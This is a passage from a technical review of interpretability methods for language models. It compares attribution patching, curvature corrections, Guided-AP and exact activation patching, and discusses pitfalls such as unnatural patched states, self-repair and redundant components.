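| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – | 89.5% |

Five steps remove most of the error on IOI in four of the five models, but they remove little of the error on factual completion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error falls from 19.8% to 3.5% on IOI but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual completion.

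Zhang and Wang write in their text that a single step lowers the top-5 error on heads by 72–90%. Apart from the greater-than task in Gemma-2-2B, where an already small error fell from 7.4% to 0.6%, the largest reduction in the rows above is 62%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on IOI. The 72–90% range instead matches the reduction in the typical error over all heads, most of which have tiny effects.

A single step can also make the estimate worse, as it did for Pythia-410M on IOI. The same happens in the toy model when b = 1. The exact effect is 0.93, but the correction changes the estimate from 3.36 to −1.76, which has the wrong sign and is further from the exact effect.

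The errors that remain on factual completion are puzzling. With enough points, integrated gradients along a single head's own path should reach the exact effect, yet in Pythia-410M on IOI the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Zhang and Wang present five curvature steps as better than the 35-point version at a fraction of the compute, but the 10-point version did slightly better than both. On factual completion, the two methods end up within half a percentage point of each other in all three models where both ran, but far from the exact effects. This may be because the measured patch and the estimates don't describe quite the same edit, or because the metric changes very abruptly somewhere between the points. Until the cause is known, we can't safely attribute the large factual errors to curvature.

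It's also unclear how much computation the correction takes. Zhang and Wang say in one place that it takes two backward passes per head, and in another that two are enough for all heads together. These two procedures compute different things. If the experimenter moves all the heads at once, each head's entry in Hδ also contains the curvature between that head and every other head. In the "A and B" model with a = b = 0, the correct curvature term for a alone is 0, but the combined calculation gives 2, the same share of the joint effect that EAP-IG gives. These cross terms can be very large in a real model. In Qwen3-8B on IOI, Zhang and colleagues found that the median head's curvature with all the other heads was about 77 times its own curvature in magnitude.

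Correcting one head at a time avoids the cross terms but takes more computation than patching the head exactly. In Zhang and colleagues' timings on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. The correction is therefore hard to justify for a short list of suspect heads, which is how Zhang and Wang propose using it. They correct only the heads with a high reliability score. On IOI in GPT-2, this achieved 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation, but exact patches of the same heads would have removed their errors completely.

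### Better heads or better circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests circuits as a whole. A method scores every edge in the model. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges, replaces the rest with activations from the altered prompt, and measures how much of the model's performance the circuit recovers. It repeats this for circuits of different sizes and reports the area under the curve of performance against size. A method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would score 1, while choosing edges at random scores 0.27 on average.

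Edin and colleagues, like Zhang and Wang, used its public test set. The column for five curvature steps comes from Zhang and Wang, and the other columns come from Edin and colleagues. The last two tasks are multiple-choice questions and easy science questions from ARC, a set of school exam questions.

| Model and task | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | Five curvature steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
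| GPT-2, IOI | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

GIM has the best score or ties for it in every row, but in the previous table it made the estimates for the most important heads worse in 12 of 13 settings. It also found fewer of the true top five heads in eight of nine settings. In Llama-3.1-8B on facts, the share it found fell from 46% to 24%. The benchmark removes thousands of edges at once, so methods that divide up joint effects do well on it. Estimating a single head's effect accurately requires predicting what happens when that head changes and everything else responds, including the redundant attention that GIM deliberately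 ignores. GIM mostly worsens the estimates for heads with large effects. Over all the heads of Pythia-410M, it lowered the median error from 4.4% to 2.6%.

Exact patches of single edges have the same limitation on the benchmark. They scored 2.30 on IOI in GPT-2, slightly above GIM, but 1.21 on IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, well below EAP-IG. On multiple choice in Qwen2.5-0.5B, they scored 0.85, no better than plain edge attribution patching. So even a perfect estimate of each edge's own effect would not guarantee the best circuit.

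A score far above 1 means that a circuit outperforms the model it came from, not that it is more faithful. A method can reach such a score by leaving out edges that lower the metric, such as those from the negative name movers. MIB's second score measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, and GIM did about as well as EAP-IG on it. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM leads on the first score because it is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones.

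The 2025 BlackboxNLP competition used the same benchmark, and some teams improved on the standard methods by combining different methods. One such ensemble, which combines EAP-IG with a learned selection of edges, scored 2.23 on IOI in GPT-2 and 1.88 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Both scores are higher than EAP-IG's alone and just below GIM's.

Edin and colleagues' results are also a partial check on Zhang and Wang's. For plain edge attribution patching and EAP-IG, the two papers' scores differ by less than 0.1 in 11 of 12 cases. The exception is plain edge attribution patching on ARC, which scores 1.08 in one paper and 1.43 in the other. The overall agreement supports Zhang and Wang's use of the benchmark, but it doesn't test the curvature correction.

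### Measuring some patches exactly

Patching a site exactly also shows how far off its estimate was, and the estimates for other sites may have the same error. In the toy model with a = b = 0, the estimates for a and b are too high by the same amount, so patching a exactly also gives the correction for b.

Zhang and colleagues built a method called Guided-AP on this idea. For a single prompt, it works as follows:

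1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in a layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight random neurons from each group exactly.
3. Take the median of the 64 errors and add it to the estimates of all the neurons that remain unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget, 192 patches, on exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates.

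On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject-verb agreement, compared with spending the same time on exact patches of the largest estimates and correcting nothing else. On Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reduction was 11% to 24%.

The neurons sampled to estimate the error have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the error on IOI nearly doubled. The median also worked better than the mean, which a few large errors can distort.

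They compared several corrections on the same neurons. The table shows the results for IOI in Gemma-2-9B, measured as total absolute error divided by total absolute effect. The curvature and integrated-gradient rows give the results of correcting the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

| Method | Remaining error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
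| exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| one curvature step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| five curvature steps | 1.31% | 169 |
| integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125 |

Five curvature steps on 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. Even a perfect correction of those 256 leaves most of the error, which is spread in tiny amounts over the other roughly 14,000 neurons. Guided-AP does better because it shifts all of them.

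Some of that shared error may come from rounding. Every exact effect in a layer is a difference from the same baseline metric, so a rounding error in the baseline shifts all the measured effects by the same amount. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against effects read out at higher precision, the improvements on Gemma-2-9B shrank to 10%, 23% and 15%. The correction also makes little difference when finding only the most important neurons, since both methods found nearly all of the top ten.

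The time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy the experimenter needs. Bringing the error on IOI below 1% took 16.4 seconds per layer with exact patches alone and 2.1 seconds with Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, 32 exact patches reached the same target in 0.4 seconds, faster than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP did not bring the error below 1%.

For analyses with many prompts, Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 exact patches of attention heads over 50 prompts and averaged the errors for each head. They then added these averages to the heads' average estimates over 100 new prompts, without patching anything on the new prompts:

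| Model | IOI | Factual completion | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5% higher error | 75% lower | 19% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% higher error | 79% lower | 25% lower |

The results for subject-verb agreement could be due to chance. Using the 1,600 measured effects as averages, without the estimates, gave 6 to 15 times as much error as correcting the estimates. Where the correction helps, Zhang and colleagues project that it saves more time than it takes after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, exact patches of the largest estimates are a better use of the time.

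The rise of 52% probably comes from how they chose which heads to measure on each prompt. They patched the heads with the largest estimates first, so the errors they recorded for a head came mostly from prompts where its estimate was large. Suppose a head's exact effect is 2 below its estimate on half of the prompts, where the estimate is large, and 1 above it on the other half. The estimate is then too high by 0.5 on average. Measuring only the first half gives a correction of −2, which makes the corrected average too low by 1.5. Measuring heads on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias.

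Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang co-wrote both the curvature paper and the Guided-AP paper, so neither is an independent test of the other. This makes the Guided-AP paper's unfavorable results for curvature steps more convincing, but another group still needs to confirm the advantage of Guided-AP.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose an experimenter wants the effects of all 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small at one token position, on one prompt, and can afford the equivalent of 1,000 forward passes. A reasonable plan would be:

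1. Discard the neurons whose activations are the same in both runs, since patching them has no effect. If the budget covers all the others, patch them exactly and skip the remaining steps.
2. Run attribution patching, which costs about four forward passes.
3. Patch 64 neurons chosen at random from eight groups, as in Guided-AP. If most of the errors have the same sign, add their median to the estimates of the unmeasured neurons. If the signs are mixed, leave the estimates alone.
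4. Patch the 880 neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Patch 50 random neurons from those still unmeasured, to find out how good the remaining estimates are.

The last step gives a limited guarantee. If none of the 50 has an effect above some cutoff, the experimenter can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the unmeasured neurons do. But 6% of them is more than 2,000 neurons, so the check can reveal a widespread problem but will usually miss a single important neuron whose effect was badly estimated. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of neurons together, which covers more neurons per run but biases the results when the neurons interact.

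Learning a correction for each component becomes worthwhile when a single task has thousands of prompts. The experimenter should choose the measured prompts at random and test the correction on a separate set before relying on it, because it can fail as badly as it did on IOI.

Accurate effects for single edges matter less when the goal is to find a circuit. EAP-IG or GIM can rank the edges in a few passes, leaving most of the compute budget for testing the circuit. Each test replaces everything outside the circuit and takes one run per prompt for each circuit size, so 1,000 runs can test ten sizes on 100 new prompts.

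## Where exact interventions mislead

An exact patch gives the true effect of a particular edit, so it is the natural standard for judging attribution patching. But experimenters usually run it to learn what a component does in the unedited network, and the effect of the edit can differ from that. The edit may create a state that no input produces. Even if it doesn't, later components may compensate for it, or a second component may make the first look unimportant.

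### States that no input produces

In activation patching, the copied value comes from a real run, but its combination with the rest of the receiving run may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give the example of a layer that computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

where the sign of y determines the answer. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the first two neurons cancel out and only the other two matter. The receiving run has the activations (1, 1, 1, 1), which give y = 1, and the source run has (3, 3, −1, −1), which give y = −1. Patching h₂ alone produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, exactly the source run's output. An experimenter could easily conclude that h₂ carries the answer. Patching h₁ and h₂ together exposes the mistake, because y stays at 1.

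Grant and colleagues think such perfect cancellation is unlikely in practice, but they also prove that unnatural combinations are hard to avoid. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around zero, they include (r, 0) and (0, r). Replacing the first coordinate of (0, r) with that of (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre.

The general proof supposes that every swap between two natural activations gives another natural activation. Repeated swaps could then produce every combination of the values that the individual coordinates take, so the natural set would have to contain all these combinations. The only convex shapes that do are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and correlated neurons don't fill a box. The same argument applies to swaps of whole heads. It shows that some swaps leave the natural set, but not how often a typical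 swap does or how far outside it lands.

To see whether this happens in language models, Grant and colleagues measured how far, on average, edited activations would have to move to match a natural sample. They tested adding a mean difference, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of distributed alignment search (DAS). All three methods produced activations further from the natural ones than the natural baseline was. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't by itself make the methods invalid or the conclusions drawn from them wrong.

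An unnatural activation is harmless if later computation ignores the difference. This is the case when the difference lies in a direction that the next matrix maps to zero, or when only the sign of a value matters and the edit leaves the sign alone. It can do harm by switching on a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with three units that read a four-number activation h. Each unit outputs the value of its formula, or zero if the value is negative:

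- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network classifies an input as A if its three outputs add up to more than zero, and as B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The experimenter subtracts the average class B activation from the average class A activation and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation.

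| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| first B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| average of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

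Both edits change the answer to A, but the first does so through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural activation. Grant and colleagues then move the edited activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations, and the answer changes back to B. They take this as confirmation that the original flip came from leaving the natural region. The last row of the table weakens that inference, because the nearest point is the average of the two A activations and the network doesn't classify even that average as A. The activity of unit 3 is better evidence for their conclusion.

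The edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a third answer, C, wins in the unedited B run only if a separate context value exceeds 1.25. The first edit lowers this threshold to 0.75. Someone who tested the edit only at lower values would miss the change.

DAS learns which directions to patch, so its training can also discourage unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between the patched activation and the average natural activation with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, training only on a version of the penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes outside the training set.

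Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes tended to be higher when the distance was smaller (R² = 0.73). Some of these runs used the penalty and others didn't, so the penalty may improve accuracy for some reason other than the smaller distance. Grant and colleagues warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller. An ordinary patch has no learned directions, so the penalty can't improve it.

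For a single edited activation, they suggest a check along these lines:

1. Collect natural activations from inputs that should produce the intended answer, and find the ones closest to the edited activation.
2. Find the main directions in which these neighbours vary, and split the edited activation into a part that fits this variation and a leftover part.
3. Add the leftover part to other natural activations and rerun the network. If the output barely changes, the leftover part is probably harmless.

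In the three-unit network, the leftover part of the first edit is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either natural A activation doubles the sum, so the check correctly flags the edit. When the experimenter patches a whole head, the head's output is natural by construction, so the experimenter needs to check the residual stream after it. The check can still miss effects in untested contexts.

### Later components compensate

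When a component is removed, later components can partly make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. The paper compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction with its total effect, measured by replacing the layer's output with values from other prompts and letting later layers respond.

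They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also harm the layers that depend on it, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than usual. Late MLPs, which often lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2's backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

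Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the logit.

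Some of this happens without any backup component. The final layer normalization divides the residual stream by its size, and removing a head usually makes the stream slightly smaller. Everything that remains then counts for more. If the size is S before the ablation and S′ after it, and no other component responds:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

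If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in size therefore hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for 30% of self-repair.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name movers of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference on the IOI task only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding these backup heads at their usual outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so they account for part of the repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair on this task to the two negative name movers, which attend less to the names, and so suppress them less, once the name movers are gone.

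Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components don't react to damage. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their values on a statement to their values on its opposite, and measured the contribution of later components at each step.

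As the main signal weakened, the contributions of 68 of 81 later components followed a roughly straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only after damage should contribute nothing at first and then rise. Lines fitted at three steps predicted two further steps with a median error of 9% of each component's range. For 52 of the 68, the contribution to the correct verdict rose as the main signal weakened, and several of these had opposed that verdict in the intact model. On this account, what looks like repair is mostly a weakening of opposition that was already present.

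The evidence is good for the components tested, but these were chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, and most of the tests used a single task. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule. Backups that really do switch on could still exist elsewhere.

Measuring an ablation against a full swap is useful even if the broader claim fails. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting the activation of 3 to zero moves it 1.5 times as far as swapping in the value from the false statement. If the two activations are 2.2 and 1.8, setting the first to zero moves it 5.5 times as far as a swap. Relative to a swap, zero ablation is therefore a much stronger intervention on the second pair, and two studies that use different replacement values can measure different amounts of self-repair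 in the same model.

The measured effect of ablating a head is still valid when later components compensate for it, because that self-repair is part of what happens when the head fails. For heads that write to the output, the direct effect is a better guide to how much the head contributes in an intact run. Experimenters can compute both effects. If the total effect is much smaller than the direct effect, they can repeat the ablation while holding one later component at its original output. Any additional effect is the amount that this component had repaired. However, holding the component fixed is another edit and can also create an unnatural state.

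### Effects that don't add up

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example of overdetermination from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so a test that removes one rock at a time would find no cause. Backup heads are more like a case in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. That case is easier to detect because the second cause shows up once the experimenter has removed the first.

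Two components, i and j, interact if patching both has a different effect from the sum of patching each alone:

interaction = effect of both − effect of i − effect of j

If neither component feeds into the other, we can expand the joint effect as in the earlier analysis of attribution patching, with one gradient and one patch difference for each component:

effect of both ≈ gᵢ·δᵢ + gⱼ·δⱼ + ½δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½δⱼᵀHⱼⱼδⱼ + δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

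The first four terms also appear in the separate effects. The last, the cross term, is the interaction, where Hᵢⱼ is the part of H that links i and j. It has no factor of ½ because the pair occurs twice in the full sum, once in each order. If the experimenter patches only i, δⱼ is zero and the cross term vanishes. No set of single patches from the same receiving run can therefore reveal the interaction, however exactly each one is measured.

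The toy models with two components, whose values are 0 in the altered run and 2 in the intact run, show how large it can be:

| Model and direction | Effect of a | Effect of b | Effect of both | Interaction | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", a·b, restoring | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "A and B", a·b, disrupting | −4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| roughly "A or B", 4·tanh(a + b), restoring | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.00 | −3.71 | 0 |
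| roughly "A or B", 4·tanh(a + b), disrupting | −0.14 | −0.14 | −4.00 | −3.71 | −0.04 |

In the "A or B" model, disrupting either component alone does almost nothing, but disrupting both removes the behaviour. The cross term gives the exact interaction for a·b but fails for the tanh model, where the curvature is close to zero at both ends of the patch and large in between. An experimenter who suspects redundancy should therefore run the joint patch instead of estimating its effect from curvature.

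If one component feeds into the other, their separate effects may not sum to their joint effect, even in a linear network. In the earlier example with y = 3x and M = x + 2y, both separate effects include the influence of x through y, so the interaction is 7 − 7 − 6 = −6.

Components of language models can interact strongly. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Strict overdetermination, in which several components are active at once and each is sufficient on its own, is harder to find. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks are often additive, so each has a measurable effect. In practice, the danger may be that this effect falls below the cutoff for including a component in a circuit.

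Like Heimersheim and Nanda, Mueller recommends testing in both directions. If restoring a component in the altered run raises the metric by R, and disrupting it in the intact run lowers the metric by D, then D − R measures the component's interaction with everything else that differs between the prompts. The two patched runs and their two baselines are the same four runs that define this interaction. It is 4 − 0 = 4 in the "A and B" model, −3.71 in the tanh model and zero in a plain sum.

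Testing both directions for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 288 patched runs per prompt pair, whereas testing every pair of heads takes 10,296. The shorter test identifies heads that interact with other components, but doesn't identify those components. To find them, the experimenter can remove a suspected group and measure the other heads again, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does. Removing heads two at a time and looking for disruption can fail, because if three heads are each sufficient, removing any two changes nothing.

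Mueller describes another way to miss a cause, using the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a rolling boulder and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't save it. Similarly, an early component in a network can drive a later one that matters for the output, while having little effect on the output itself.

Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. It contained an important layer-3 feature with nothing leading into it. Their search had used the model's output as the only metric, which hid how the model computes that feature. When Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the metric, the new circuit led from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of number lists and rising sequences.

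### What a single exact patch supports

A single exact patch measures how much the metric moves when a particular value is put at a particular site, on one pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates the same quantity, so the exact patch is the right reference for it. But a perfect estimate is as misleading as the patch it matches. In the layer where h₁ and h₂ cancel, the gradient for h₂ is −1 and the patch difference is 2, so the estimated effect is −2. This equals the exact effect and would lead to the same wrong conclusion about h₂.

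Stronger claims need further runs:

| Claim | What it needs beyond one exact patch |
|---|---|
| the site can influence this output | nothing, if the effect is clearly above rounding error |
| the model doesn't need the component | several replacement values, and joint ablation with possible backups |
| the component carries this information in ordinary runs | patches in both directions, joint patches with correlated components, and a check for unnatural states |
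| the component accounts for a given share of the behaviour | joint patches showing that the separate effects add up |
| the component plays the same role throughout a task | held-out prompts with different wording and structure |

A patch that changes the output is more informative than one that doesn't, because it proves that the site can affect the output. When a patch has no effect, a backup component may have compensated, a second component may have been doing the same job, or the replacement value may have been too close to the original.
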